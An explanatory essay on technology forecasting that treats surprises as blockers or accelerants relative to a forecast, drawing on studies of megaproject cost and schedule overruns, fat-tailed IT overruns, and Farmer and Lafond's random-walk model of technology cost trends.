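# When Surprises Delay Technology and When They Speed It Up

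## What does it mean for a surprise to delay or speed up a technology?

Technology forecasting means estimating in advance what a technology will cost, how well it will perform, or when it will reach a stated goal. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) compares two technologies that turned out very differently, solar and nuclear power. In 1956 a solar module, the finished panel that turns sunlight into electricity, cost $256 per watt of capacity, or about $1,910 in 2013 dollars. By 2013 the price had fallen to $0.82, a drop by a factor of roughly 2,330 after inflation. The first commercial nuclear power plant also opened in 1956, but electricity from US nuclear plants became two to three times more expensive over the following decades.

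The two histories measure different costs, as Farmer and Lafond point out. The nuclear figure is the cost of power from a finished plant in the year it opened. The solar figure covers only the panel, and the rest of a solar plant has not fallen in price as fast. In *Renewable power generation costs in 2025*, an International Renewable Energy Agency survey, Dardour, Ayres and Zamora (2026) put modules and inverters (which convert the panels' current for the grid) at about 35% of the cost of a new solar plant, averaged over the countries they examined. Still, later events fit the same pattern. Modules sold in Europe hit record low prices in 2025, and in early 2026 they cost between $0.07 and $0.25 per watt depending on type. Vogtle 3 and 4, two reactors completed in the US state of Georgia in 2024, ran far over budget and schedule and bankrupted their manufacturer, Westinghouse, according to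 *The consequences of high SMR operating costs in electricity markets* (2026).

### Surprises exist relative to a forecast

A price is a surprise only if someone expected a different one, so a price history alone can't show surprises. For example, Farmer and Lafond report that for several decades US forecasts of nuclear costs were too low by roughly a factor of three.

A surprise is a development that a particular forecast or plan did not include. It is a blocker if it makes a result arrive later or cost more than forecast, and an accelerant if it makes the result arrive earlier or cost less. *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (2026) describes how, during the 1970s and 80s, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered a string of design changes to plants already under construction. Each order was a blocker for a utility whose budget assumed the original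 design. In 2025, Chinese manufacturers had built so many factories that they often sold solar modules close to or below the cost of making them. This glut was an accelerant for buyers whose price forecasts had left it out, because modules cost less than they had predicted.

Both words describe an event relative to what people had planned for. The same order from the regulator would not have surprised a utility that had set aside the right amount of money and time for new rules.

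This matters because people forecast technology in two ways, and each leaves out different things. One way is to list the steps and add them up. In *Intuitive Prediction*, the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977) give the example of a building that will be finished on time only if no materials arrive late, no workers strike and the weather is not unusual. Each disturbance is unlikely, but if there are ten independent ones, each with a 5% chance, the probability that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Planners tend to underestimate this combined risk, and Kahneman and Tversky add that the margin usually allowed for slippage is rarely large enough. The other way, which they recommend, is to ask how long similar projects usually take. Project managers now call the step-by-step estimate the inside view and the comparison with similar projects the outside view, terms that PMI's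 *Planning for the planning fallacy* explains for practitioners.

The other way is to extend a trend, which amounts to taking an outside view of a technology's own past. In the version that Farmer and Lafond use, the cost of a technology follows

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t),

where y(t) is the natural logarithm of the cost in year t. Working in logarithms turns equal percentage changes into equal steps. The drift μ is the average yearly step, and n(t) is whatever that year added to or took away from the average. The forecaster estimates μ by averaging the yearly changes on record. Every past strike, shortage, lucky discovery and new regulation is therefore already in μ, whether or not the forecaster has heard of it. "Every technology has its own story", Farmer and Lafond write, but the method does not need the story. Only n(t), the departure from the average, can surprise someone who forecasts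 this way.

Whether a surprise counts as a delay depends on the forecast it is compared with. Suppose a factory makes battery cells at $100 each, and its engineers plan a new coating line that will bring the cost down to $80 within a year. In May a fire at a supplier holds up the line for months, and the year ends with cells at $90. Compared with the engineers' plan, the fire is a blocker that added $10 to the cost of each cell. An analyst at the same firm had ignored the plan and forecast $90, because costs had fallen by an average of 10% a year over two decades that included fires, strikes and late deliveries. Compared with that forecast, the fire is neutral, because it did no more damage than the mishaps of a usual year.

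The second method, though, does not show what caused a departure from the trend. The engineers can point to the fire and say how much it set them back. If the year had ended at $97, the analyst would have known that costs were $7 above trend but could not have told from the curve alone whether the fire was responsible.

### Which estimate counts as the forecast

Even a single project has several forecasts, since planners revise their estimates as they go. Cantarelli, Molin and colleagues (2012), in *Characteristics of Cost Overruns for Dutch Transport Infrastructure Projects*, followed 37 Dutch roads, railways, bridges and tunnels. Between the formal decision to build and the start of construction, the estimates rose by 19.7% on average. Final costs were then 4.5% below the newer estimates. The same projects therefore show mostly bad surprises when measured from the decision to build, but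 slightly good ones when measured from the start of construction. Using a baseline before the formal decision makes an even bigger difference. Politicians often commit informally well before the formal vote, and in two case studies the overrun was four to five times larger when the researchers measured it from that earlier moment.

People with a stake in the number know that it depends on which forecast is used as the baseline. When Flyvbjerg, Bruzelius and Rothengatter (2003) published figures in *Megaprojects and Risk* for the Great Belt and Øresund links, two large Scandinavian crossings, the management objected. It wanted to leave out design changes that politicians had approved and start from a budget drawn up after those changes. That would have made a set of blockers part of the forecast.

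The argument resurfaced in 2018, when Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui proposed measuring overruns from the budget at the signing of contracts, which on average makes them smaller. Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018) replied in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* that this baseline is right for judging contractors, but not for judging whether the people who approved the project were well informed. "There is not one given baseline that is right", they wrote. That seems correct. The estimate made at approval is better for studying surprises, because a later one leaves out whatever went wrong between approval and contract. An overrun here is therefore the actual cost or duration minus the approval estimate, as a percentage of that estimate.

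### Projects and fields

A project has one roughly fixed deliverable, such as a particular tunnel or reactor. A field has a measure that many groups try to improve, such as the price of a watt of solar capacity, and no defined end. I say "roughly" because designs change. *How Common Is Cost Overrun and Cost Growth?* observes that a project with a large overrun is almost never exactly the one that planners first costed, because somebody has since revised the design.

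One event can affect a project and its field differently. The Tweede Heinenoordtunnel was the first bored tunnel in the Netherlands, and the unfamiliar method partly explains why it cost 164% more than estimated. For the project, this was a blocker. Whether it held back Dutch tunnelling depends on what later builders learned from it, which the overrun doesn't measure. The distinction also complicates the opening contrast between nuclear and solar power. Both histories measure a field, but each point in the nuclear series comes from very large projects, while factories make small solar modules in enormous numbers.

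A performance curve records a technology's cost or performance over time or over cumulative production, the total number of units ever made. Moore's law and Wright's law are two regularities used to extend these curves. Gordon Moore, later head of the chip maker Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. In its general form, Moore's law holds that a technology's cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each year, with a different percentage for each technology. Wright's law, named after a 1936 study of aircraft manufacture, holds that cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles.

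The two laws often give the same answer. If cumulative production grows by a steady percentage each year, it doubles at regular intervals, and nobody can use the data to tell the laws apart. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) writes the relation as μ = ωr, where μ is the yearly change in log cost, r is the yearly growth of log cumulative production, and ω is the change in log cost per unit change in log production. For solar modules, the paper estimates ω at −0.380, so each doubling cuts the price by about 23% (2 to the power −0.380 is 0.77). With r at 0.318, μ is −0.121, a fall of roughly 11% a year, which matches the drift the paper measures directly.

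Moore's law and Wright's law give different forecasts when production grows at an unusual rate. Suppose a government subsidy makes cumulative solar production double in a single year, when it normally grows by about 37%. Someone relying on Moore's law expects an 11% fall in price, sees a fall of about 23%, and records an accelerant. Someone relying on Wright's law who knows the production figures expects the 23% fall, and is surprised only by the subsidy. This second reading assumes that production drives cost down. Lafond and colleagues caution that low prices may also increase demand, and therefore production. If so, a subsidy would bring less progress than Wright's law suggests.

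### Late, or merely expensive

A project can exceed its budget without finishing late. *Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage* (2019) treats cost overrun and schedule overrun as two quantities, each measured from its baseline at the decision to build. For example, a builder can pay for unplanned night shifts and still open on the promised day, which is a cost surprise but not a schedule surprise. Delays usually add to the cost, but the amount added by a given delay varies from site to site.

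In a field with a steady trend, dividing a price surprise by the size of the yearly drift converts it into time. A price 20% above forecast is 0.18 higher in logarithms. For solar modules, whose drift Farmer and Lafond put at −0.10 a year, that means the price is running about 1.8 years late. The same gap amounts to a little over four months for transistors, whose drift is −0.50, and nine years for US milk production, whose drift is −0.02. So a blocker that raises costs by a given percentage causes a much longer delay in a slow field than in a fast one. The conversion doesn't work where costs drift upward, as they did in US nuclear power, because the trend never reaches a lower price.

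A single forecast date is of little use without an estimate of how far off it might be, because yearly departures from the trend are unpredictable. Their typical size is the volatility, K, which is the standard deviation of the yearly changes. For solar modules, K is about 0.15, which is larger than the drift. If the departures follow a normal distribution, the price will rise in about one year out of four even while the downward trend continues.

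A probability distribution over dates gives, for each year, the chance that the goal has been reached by then. For example, suppose a forecaster wants to know when solar modules will cost half what they cost today, and assumes for simplicity that the drift of −0.10 and the volatility of 0.15 are known exactly and that each year's departure from the drift is independent of the last. The chance that the price is at half or less reaches 10% after 3.4 years, 50% after about 7, and 90% after about 14. The 80% interval runs from the 10% date to the 90% date, and it should be wider if the forecaster has to estimate the drift from a short record.

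The early end of the interval is three and a half years before the middle, and the late end is seven years after it. Good and bad departures in log cost are assumed to be equally likely and equally large. The asymmetry comes from translating costs into dates, because a run of bad years leaves more time in which further bad years can happen. This may explain some of technology's apparent tendency to run late. A distribution also makes surprise a matter of degree. Arrival after 9 years would be later than the middle of the forecast but hardly remarkable, whereas arrival after 25 would suggest that the forecaster had misjudged the field.

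Forecasts of AI have met surprises in both directions. Ajeya Cotra's "Bio Anchors", a 2020 forecast of when AI would transform the economy, assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* puts the actual rate at about 200%, which makes the faster progress a large accelerant relative to that forecast. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, named 2027 as the most likely year for fully autonomous coding, but the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that this date was later moved back. The later date is only a revised forecast, but if it proves right, whatever caused the delay was a blocker relative to the original one. Two cases with different baselines can't show which kind of surprise is more common. The question is which features of a field make its surprises more likely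 to cause delays or speed things up, once we set aside the forecaster's own habits, and which of those features AI development has. The answer may be different for data centres, which have to be built, than for the algorithms that run in them.

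## How far do large projects run over budget and schedule?

Most large projects cost more than the estimate at approval and finish later than planned, but the typical overrun varies greatly by type of project. Bent Flyvbjerg, a professor of project management at Oxford and the IT University of Copenhagen, has the largest collection of figures, a database of about 16,000 projects in 136 countries. He and the journalist Dan Gardner drew on it for their 2023 book, *How Big Things Get Done*. *Why do large projects go over budget?*, a strategy+business article about the book, reports that 91.5% of the projects went over budget, over schedule or both.

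The 91.5% figure sounds worse than it is, because it counts a project that opened a week late the same as one that opened ten years late. If planners underestimated cost half the time and duration half the time, and the two errors were independent, three quarters of projects would still miss at least one target. Late projects also tend to go over budget, so the expected share would be below 75%. The 91.5% figure therefore suggests that estimates are generally too low, but the size of the overruns is more informative than their frequency.

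### Average overruns by type of project

Lin's *The Sobering Reality of Project Cost Overruns* lists average cost overruns from the book. The highest are 238% for nuclear waste storage, 157% for the Olympic Games and 120% for nuclear power, and the lowest is about 1% for solar power. Inside Climate News' *What Lego—Yes, Lego—Can Teach Us About Avoiding Energy Project Boondoggles* ranks transmission lines, wind farms and fossil-fuel plants, in that order, as the next lowest after solar. It puts hydroelectric dams and nuclear plants among the projects most prone to huge overruns.

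Benjamin Sovacool and Hanee Ryu of Boston University collected a separate dataset of 662 energy projects in 83 countries, built between 1936 and 2024. Hurley's announcement for the university puts the average cost overrun at 40% and the average delay at almost two years. Power Magazine's *Beyond Traditional Controls* reports that the projects cost $1.358 trillion in total, about two thirds more than the $812 billion budgeted. Since the total overran by a larger percentage than the average project did, projects with big budgets must have tended to overrun by a larger percentage than those with small ones.

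The differences between technologies are again large. pv magazine's *Nuclear power carries highest investment risk, solar shows lowest, say US researchers* (2025) gives these averages from the study, where a minus sign means that projects came in under budget:

| Type of project | Cost overrun | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 102.5% | 35 months |
| Hydropower | 36.7% | 27 months |
| Geothermal | 20.7% | 11 months |
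| Solar | −2.2% | about 1 month |
| Transmission lines | −3.6% | about 1 month |

Carbon capture (14.9%), bioenergy (10.7%), fossil-fuel plants (9.7%), hydrogen (6.4%) and wind (5.2%) fall in between. Only nuclear power is above the overall average of 40%, so that average depends heavily on how many reactors are in the sample.

Sovacool and Ryu also found that the risk of cost escalation rises sharply in projects above 1,561 megawatts, which is more than the output of a single large reactor. Few solar or wind farms are that big, so the higher risk may partly reflect the type of technology rather than the size of the project.

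### Lateness is more widespread than overspending

Delays matter more than costs for forecasting dates, and the two do not always go together. Nuclear plants in the Boston University data took 64% longer than planned. Geothermal plants took 58.8% longer, even though their average delay was only 11 months, because they had much shorter planned construction times.

*Maintaining capital discipline in the rush to net-zero energy systems* (Greig, Techau and colleagues, 2025) covers low-carbon energy and industrial projects completed between 1980 and 2023. It measures overruns against the estimates made at the final investment decision, when the developer commits the money. On average, projects cost 84% more than estimated (482 projects) and took 51% longer than planned (401 projects). Without nuclear power, the average cost overrun drops to 17%, but the average schedule overrun drops only to 39%.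 Hydrogen made by electrolysis had the worst delays of any technology in the study, whereas in the Boston University data, hydrogen projects ran just 6.4% over budget.

*Overspend?* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2012) found a similar pattern in 1,355 public-sector IT projects, where the typical project had no cost overrun but took 24% longer than expected. One possible reason is that a contractor on a fixed price can absorb extra costs, so they never appear in the customer's accounts, but nobody can absorb a delay in the same way.

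Solar farms did best on both measures in Greig and colleagues' data. They point out that panel prices fell so steeply that developers could reliably buy the equipment for less than they had budgeted, except when the pandemic and trade restrictions on China disrupted supply. The savings probably offset overruns elsewhere in the project. The falling prices were an accelerant for developers who hadn't budgeted for them, and the average overrun was small because accelerants and blockers largely cancelled out. Standard designs and repetitive site work probably helped as well.

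### What a fat tail is

The average overrun can be a poor guide to a single project. *Technical annex OGP nuclear power reference classes*, from Britain's National Infrastructure Commission, covers 128 projects involving pressurised-water reactors, the most common type of nuclear plant. Their average cost overrun was 95%, but the median was 47%. A minority of projects with far larger overruns pulled the average up.

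Under a normal distribution, extreme cases become rare very quickly. A value at least three standard deviations above the mean turns up about once in 740 draws, and one at least six standard deviations above it about once in a billion. A fat-tailed distribution thins out much more slowly. The usual model is the Pareto distribution. Let X be a project's actual cost divided by its estimated cost. Beyond some cutoff x₀,

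P(X > x) = (x₀/x)^α.

The parameter α sets how fast the tail thins out, and a lower α means a fatter tail. Doubling x multiplies the probability by 2^(−α), however large x is. If α is 1, projects that cost at least 20 times their estimate are half as common as those that cost at least 10 times their estimate, and those that cost at least 40 times their estimate are a quarter as common.

The average is infinite when α is 1. If projects are grouped into bands of 10 to 20 times the estimate, 20 to 40 times, 40 to 80 times and so on, each band at this value of α has half as many projects as the one before, but their cost ratios are twice as high. Every band therefore adds the same amount to the average, and because the model has no last band, the sum grows without limit. Each band adds more than the one before if α is below 1 and less if α is above 1, in which case the mean of the tail is αx₀/(α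 − 1). The variance depends on squared ratios, which increase faster, so it is finite only when α is above 2.

Any real set of projects has a finite average, because the money available is finite, but in practice an α of 1 or less means that the average never settles down as more projects enter the data. It drifts for a while, then jumps when a project has a record overrun. Someone who budgets for the average of the last thousand projects may find that the next thousand cost several times as much.

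*The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (2025), by Flyvbjerg, Budzier, Aaen and colleagues, estimated α for 23 types of project. IT was the only type with an α at or below 1. Percival's *When IT Projects Go Wild* reports that the α for IT was 0.92 and that the dataset covered 11,011 projects, 5,360 of them in IT. With an α of 0.92, about 12% of the projects that pass the cutoff reach ten times the cutoff.

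*Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (2026) instead divides 11,011 projects into "modular natives", the types that builders assemble from many copies of a standard unit, and all other types. The modular natives have an α of 2.63, so only about one project in 430 past the cutoff reaches ten times that level. The other types together have an α of 0.97. The paper concludes that modular and bespoke projects belong to two regimes of risk. But IT, with its α of 0.92, almost certainly falls into the second group and would make up about half of it or more. The 0.97 may therefore describe software better than it describes types such as dams or railways, most of which had an α above 1 when the 2025 comparison treated them separately.

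### The typical IT project and the disastrous one

Fewer than one in five IT projects account for practically all of the average IT cost overrun. Percival notes that only about 41% of the IT projects in the 23-type comparison went over budget, compared with 97% of nuclear plants and every Olympic Games. But about 18% went over by more than half, and those projects overran by 453% on average. Even if every other IT project had come in exactly on budget, the average overrun would still be about 82% (18% × 453%).

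*The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) gives the most detailed account of this distribution. It covers 5,392 projects completed between 2002 and 2014 and compares actual with estimated cost for 4,677 of them. The median ratio of actual to estimated cost was 1.0, or on budget, and projects fell below their estimates about as often as they exceeded them. The mean ratio was 1.8, however, and 495 projects, about one in ten, cost more than double their estimates.

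The worst ratio in the sample was 280, for a small job customising workflow software that was budgeted at $1,500 and cost $425,000. This one project adds about 6 percentage points to the sample's average overrun, although its cost is tiny compared with a power station's budget.

*Why Your IT Project Might Be Riskier Than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011) reported a mean cost overrun of 27% in an earlier sample of 1,471 projects. A sixth of those projects had average overruns of 200% on cost and almost 70% on schedule. A fat tail could explain the rise in the mean from 27% to 80%, because a larger sample is more likely to include rare, extreme overruns. But the samples also differ in other ways, so the rise doesn't prove that the tail is fat.

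The evidence that IT overruns have no finite average is weaker than the evidence that their tail is very fat. In the 2022 study, α depends on where the tail is taken to begin. (The values here are one lower than the published ones, to match the formula above.) When the tail started at projects exactly on budget, α was 2.2. The best-fitting cutoff was twice the estimate, and it gave an α of 1.3, which implies a finite average but an infinite variance. α fell below 1 only with a cutoff between about 7 and 19 times the estimate. The value of 0.92 in the 2025 comparison comes from a similar number of IT projects, and the difference may be due more to the choice of cutoff than to new data.

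The estimate of 0.92 for α is also quite uncertain statistically. Flyvbjerg and colleagues resampled their data thousands of times, letting the cutoff vary, and α had a standard deviation of 0.20, so the true value could be above or below 1. They also tested a lognormal distribution, a common alternative with a long upper tail but always a finite mean, and the Pareto tail fitted the overruns clearly better.

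The reason IT is the extreme case is unsettled. *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* lists four existing explanations: the field is young, software is intangible, its goals are often vague, and its users resist it. The data neither prove nor rule out any of these. The paper also suggests two more, bespoke design and hasty decisions. Problems may also spread between connected parts of a system, which the 2022 study simulated.

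A simpler reason may be that small budgets leave more room for huge ratios. A $1,500 job can cost 280 times its estimate without ruining anyone, but somebody would cancel a $10 billion reactor long before it reached that ratio. But Flyvbjerg and colleagues divided their IT projects into three groups by size and found similar tails in each. Because half of the projects had budgets below $0.7 million, the comparison covers mostly small projects and can't show whether billion-dollar projects have a similar tail.

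The schedule data are more relevant to timelines, but the study had fewer of them, with planned and actual durations for 962 projects. The tail began at 1.08 times the planned duration, with α at 2.3, so both the mean and the variance are finite. Under that fit, half of the projects that run more than 8% late finish within about 1.5 times the planned duration, and one in ten takes more than 2.9 times as long as planned. The choice of cutoffs may explain why delays appear to have a thinner tail than costs, since costs gave an α of 2.2 when the tail started at nearly the same place.

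Flyvbjerg and colleagues review an earlier study of 106 software projects at one company, in which the average project took twice as long as estimated. The study described the delays with a lognormal distribution.

### How far the figures can be trusted

One research group produced most of these numbers, and outsiders can't check many of them. In their 2018 reply to critics, Flyvbjerg and colleagues agreed that data should ideally be public but said sources often insist on non-disclosure agreements. Greig and colleagues did supply their raw data, but their study isn't a fully independent check because Alexander Budzier, Flyvbjerg's regular co-author, co-wrote it.

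Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018), in *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*, criticized both the baseline and the sample behind the best-known result on transport, that 86% of projects go over budget and the average overrun is 28%. They argued that the original sample of 258 projects does not represent transport projects in general, relies too much on other people's studies and should have contained 383 projects.

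Flyvbjerg and colleagues replied that they had called the sample unrepresentative themselves in 2002. They argued that it is biased towards low overruns, because organisations that keep good records probably manage projects well in other respects, managers with embarrassing results have a motive to withhold them, and those who do share data can pick the most flattering estimate. These reasons are plausible, but they are not measurements. The sample could also be biased towards high overruns, since a notorious failure leaves behind more audits and newspaper articles than a road that opened on time. Flyvbjerg and colleagues were right that the proper sample size hardly depends on how many projects exist in the world, but neither a bigger sample nor statistical significance would correct selection bias.

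Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui instead cited the Grattan Institute, an Australian think tank, which had written that most Australian transport projects finish close to their announced costs. That claim rested mainly on 542 projects from a consultancy's database, of which 34% went over budget. The institute had removed 56 outliers and assumed that the 68% of projects with missing early costs had no early overruns. Among 51 projects that its researchers documented by hand, 65% went over budget, and the average overrun was 52%. Flyvbjerg and colleagues also found that in one of Love's studies, 55 of 58 Australian projects had exceeded their budgets, even when overruns were measured from the contract. The exact figure of 86% may not hold everywhere, but the criticism does little to weaken the finding that transport overruns are common and often large.

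In *On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era*, Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019) again criticized Flyvbjerg's conclusions, attributing them to "methodological artifacts." They mainly disputed the explanation that planners are too optimistic, which could be wrong even if the overruns are as large as reported.

The choice of baseline can affect the percentages more than any of this, as it did for the Dutch transport projects that Cantarelli and colleagues followed. The IT study measured from the final business case, and the 23-type comparison from the final investment decision, so both include overruns after approval but leave out increases during early planning.

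Selection is also a problem for the IT data, because only 29 of the 367 firms the researchers approached agreed to take part. But nearly half of the projects came from US federal agencies, which have to report their IT costs. The researchers obtained those records through freedom-of-information requests, so agencies could not decline to take part because their results were bad. The difference in overruns between the two sources was not statistically significant, which makes it less likely that the fat tail is a result of which firms volunteered.

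Cancelled projects are a more serious gap, at least for timelines. The IT data leave them out, and Greig and colleagues include only projects that developers financed and built. A cancelled project has no final cost or completion date. For predicting when a planned system will be running, it counts as later than every finished project in the sample. Average delays among completed projects therefore understate how long people wait for planned projects.

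### The ranking of project types

The ranking of project types by cost overrun is more reliable than any single percentage. Flyvbjerg's database, the Boston University study and Greig and colleagues all show large cost overruns for nuclear power and small ones, or none, for solar. A different baseline would change all the figures, but it would reverse the ranking only if it lowered nuclear overruns by about 100 percentage points and barely changed those for solar.

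The nuclear figures agree on schedule as well. energyskeptic's *Why large projects fail. Especially Renewable Energy* gives Flyvbjerg's average delay as 65%, compared with 64% in the Boston University data and 61% for the pressurised-water reactors. The world has built only several hundred power reactors, so the datasets probably share many of them, which makes the agreement weaker evidence than it looks.

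Project types with similar results can switch order from one study to another. Solar does slightly better than transmission lines in Flyvbjerg's ranking and slightly worse in the Boston University data, though both put wind just ahead of fossil-fuel plants. Because the studies chose their projects so differently, a gap of a few percentage points is weak evidence that one type does better than another.

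IT's rank among project types changes with the measure used. It is among the best by the share of projects over budget, near the middle by the share more than 50% over, and at the bottom for extreme overruns, because its cost distribution has such a fat tail. Which measure matters most depends on how many projects a buyer is paying for. A department that commissions one software system will most likely end up near its budget and somewhat late. A government that commissions several hundred will almost certainly have a few extreme overruns, and those few can determine the cost of the whole programme.

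## How well do past rates of improvement predict future ones?

Technologies such as solar modules and memory chips have a cost for every year, whereas a construction project usually has only one approved estimate and one outcome. A researcher can therefore pick any past date in a technology's cost record, extend the trend from there and compare the forecast with what happened next. Farmer and Lafond did this thousands of times and derived a formula for how large the errors should be, which helps to separate unusual surprises from ordinary ones.

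### How the error grows with the horizon

In Farmer and Lafond's model, log cost y changes each year by the drift μ plus a shock n of typical size K. This is a random walk with drift, so the effects of shocks are permanent. Suppose a shortage of silicon leaves solar modules 10% more expensive than the trend implied. In a random walk, the price resumes its usual decline from the new level, so later prices are all 10% higher than they would have been. Many older studies instead fitted a straight line through the logarithms of past costs, which implies that the price should soon return to the line. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially over short horizons.

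The cost τ years from now is

y(t+τ) = y(t) + μτ + n(t+1) + … + n(t+τ).

Nobody knows the coming shocks, so the forecast leaves them out. Nobody knows μ exactly either, and the forecaster has to use an estimate, μ̂, which is the average of the last m yearly changes. (The intermediate years cancel out of this average, so μ̂ depends only on the first and last costs in the record.) The forecast is y(t) + μ̂τ. Subtracting it from the outcome gives

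error = τ(μ − μ̂) + n(t+1) + … + n(t+τ).

The coming shocks are τ independent draws with variance K² each, and the variances of independent quantities add, so together they contribute τK². The estimate μ̂ averages m draws and has a variance of K²/m. Any mistake in it recurs every year, which multiplies the mistake by τ and its variance by τ². Past shocks are independent of future ones, so the contributions simply add:

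variance of the error = K²(τ + τ²/m).

The τ in the brackets represents future luck. On its own, it would make the typical error grow with the square root of the horizon, so looking four times as far ahead would double the error. The τ²/m represents uncertainty about the true trend, and the error it causes grows in direct proportion to the horizon. The two terms are equal when τ = m, so when a forecast looks further ahead than the record reaches back, a wrong trend is expected to add more error than luck.

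For solar modules, with K at 0.15 and 33 yearly changes on record, the typical error in a forecast ten years ahead is 0.54 in logarithms, or a factor of 1.7 in either direction. With only five yearly changes, it would be a factor of 2.3.

The forecaster also has to estimate the volatility, K, and a short record can make it look lower than it is. When errors are measured relative to the estimated volatility, their squares average (m − 1)/(m − 3) times what the formula gives, or twice as much when m is 5. These relative errors follow Student's t distribution, which has fatter tails than the normal.

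The formula assumes that each year's shock is independent of the last. In most cost records, however, a year above trend tends to precede another year above trend (positive autocorrelation). Farmer and Lafond allow for this by replacing n(t) with v(t) + θv(t−1), where the v's are independent. If θ is positive, a shock that adds 1% to cost this year adds a further θ% next year, so its permanent effect is about (1 + θ)%. Lafond and colleagues show that over long horizons this multiplies the squared error by about (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²). Farmer and Lafond needed a θ of 0.63 to match the errors they observed, which makes the squared error 1.9 times as large and the typical error about 38% larger.

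It isn't clear why θ has to be so high. The average measured directly from the cost records is only about 0.25, and much of that could come from how people compile the data, because taking yearly averages of a pure random walk produces a θ of about 0.27. One possible reason for the rest is that a technology's drift changes over time, which a model with a constant μ can only treat as extra noise. Farmer and Lafond accept that their model may be misspecified, particularly because it uses the same θ for every technology.

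The choice of θ matters most for unlikely outcomes. Farmer and Lafond used price data up to 2013, when a watt of solar capacity cost $0.82, to forecast the price in 2030. Their central forecast was about $0.15 in 2013 dollars, with a roughly 5% chance that the price would be higher than in 2013. Setting θ to zero lowers that chance to just over 1%.

For 2026, the middle of the forecast is about $0.22. European prices early that year were $0.07 to $0.25, or roughly $0.05 to $0.18 after adjusting for inflation. These are all below the middle of the forecast, so solar modules have improved faster than even their own past trend implied. The prices also fall within the 95% interval, but this is a weak test of the forecast because the interval runs from about $0.04 to $1.20.

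### Forecasts made as if from the past

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies, mostly from a Santa Fe Institute database, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. For each technology, they used hindcasting: they pretended to be at a past date, with only the last six years of costs (m = 5), and forecast the cost in every later year on record. This produced 8,212 forecasts, of which 6,391 were for 20 years ahead or less.

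To compare such different cases, they divided each error by the estimated volatility and by the growth in error that the formula predicts for that horizon. If the model is right, the error in a three-year forecast for transistors and the error in a fifteen-year forecast for Japanese beer should then come from the same distribution. With θ at 0.63, the errors fit a single t distribution about as well as expected given random variation. With θ at 0.25, the probability of a fit that poor was about 1% or less, and with θ at zero, the formula predicted squared errors about half as large as the real ones.

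Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 to fit these errors, so the agreement on their overall size is not independent evidence. The way the errors grow with the horizon is better evidence, because a single adjustable number could easily have failed to fit all 20 horizons.

The 8,212 forecasts also contain less data than their number suggests, because forecasts for the same technology overlap. Long records also produce far more forecasts than short ones, and the 79-year record of US milk production accounts for 2,701 of them, about a third. Farmer and Lafond accounted for the overlap by simulating many artificial datasets of the same shape, and they report that giving each technology equal weight did not change the results qualitatively.

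They found little sign of heavy tails beyond those that come from estimating K. In simulated random walks, fat-tailed shocks increased forecast errors mainly at short horizons, whereas the real errors were larger than the simple formula predicted at every horizon. IT projects are very different, with a small minority costing many times their estimates. This is probably partly because a field's yearly cost is an average across many producers, so a disaster at one factory can ruin its owner but barely change the average price.

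Cost forecasts for up to 11 years ahead were not clearly biased in either direction. Beyond that, costs tended to fall a little less than forecast. Few records are long enough to test forecasts that far ahead, so this is only weak evidence that blockers have the larger effect in the long run.

### Faster fields are also more volatile

Farmer and Lafond's estimates for four well-known technologies are below. The last column is calculated from the other two, assuming normally distributed shocks.

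| Technology | Drift (μ) | Volatility (K) | Chance that cost rises in a given year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | −0.50 | 0.24 | 2% |
| DRAM (computer memory) | −0.45 | 0.38 | 12% |
| Solar modules | −0.10 | 0.15 | 25% |
| US nuclear electricity | +0.13 | 0.22 | 72% |

Nuclear costs were slightly less volatile than transistor costs, and the two differed mainly in their trends. Someone who had extended the nuclear trend would have expected most of the cost increases that shocked the builders.

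Across the 53 improving technologies, volatility rises with speed. The best-fitting line is

K = 0.02 + 0.76 × (rate of improvement),

where the rate of improvement is −μ. The line accounts for 87% of the variation in K. It gives a volatility of about 0.06 for a field that improves at 0.05 a year and 0.40 for one that improves at 0.50. So a rapidly improving field has larger surprises in both directions, measured in cost. Relative to the trend, though, it is no less steady than a slow one. The ratio of volatility to drift on the fitted line is about 0.8 for the fastest fields and 1.8 for one that improves at 0.02 a year, which matters when converting errors in cost into errors in years.

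Farmer and Lafond knew of no reason to expect this relationship in advance. They suggest that investors in technology may face a trade-off between risk and return, or that faster improvement may amplify fluctuations.

Sample selection also explains some of this pattern. A technology that improves slowly but fluctuates a lot will fail a test for significant improvement, so it is left off the graph. US corn, with a drift of −0.02 and a volatility of 0.17, and onshore gas pipelines (−0.02 and 0.14) were both excluded for this reason. Selection can't be the whole explanation, because the test doesn't exclude technologies that improve quickly and smoothly. All five technologies with a rate of improvement above 0.3 (transistors, DRAM, hard disks, laser diodes and DNA sequencing) had volatilities of at least 0.24, while the other 48 had volatilities of around 0.15 or below. The slope of the line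 therefore depends heavily on these five technologies, four of which are computer or electronic hardware.

### Does time or production predict better?

All of these forecasts use only time, as Moore's law does. Wright's law uses cumulative production instead. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) compared these two laws and four other formulas on 62 technologies. One of the four, Goddard's, uses annual production, on the idea that large-scale manufacture is cheaper. Another is Wright's law with a one-year delay, and the other two combine cumulative production with either annual production or time.

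Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. The formula that combined time with cumulative production fitted past costs well but forecast so poorly that Nagy and colleagues left it out of the final comparison. Time and cumulative production usually rise together, so it is very hard to tell from a short record how much of the fall in cost is due to each.

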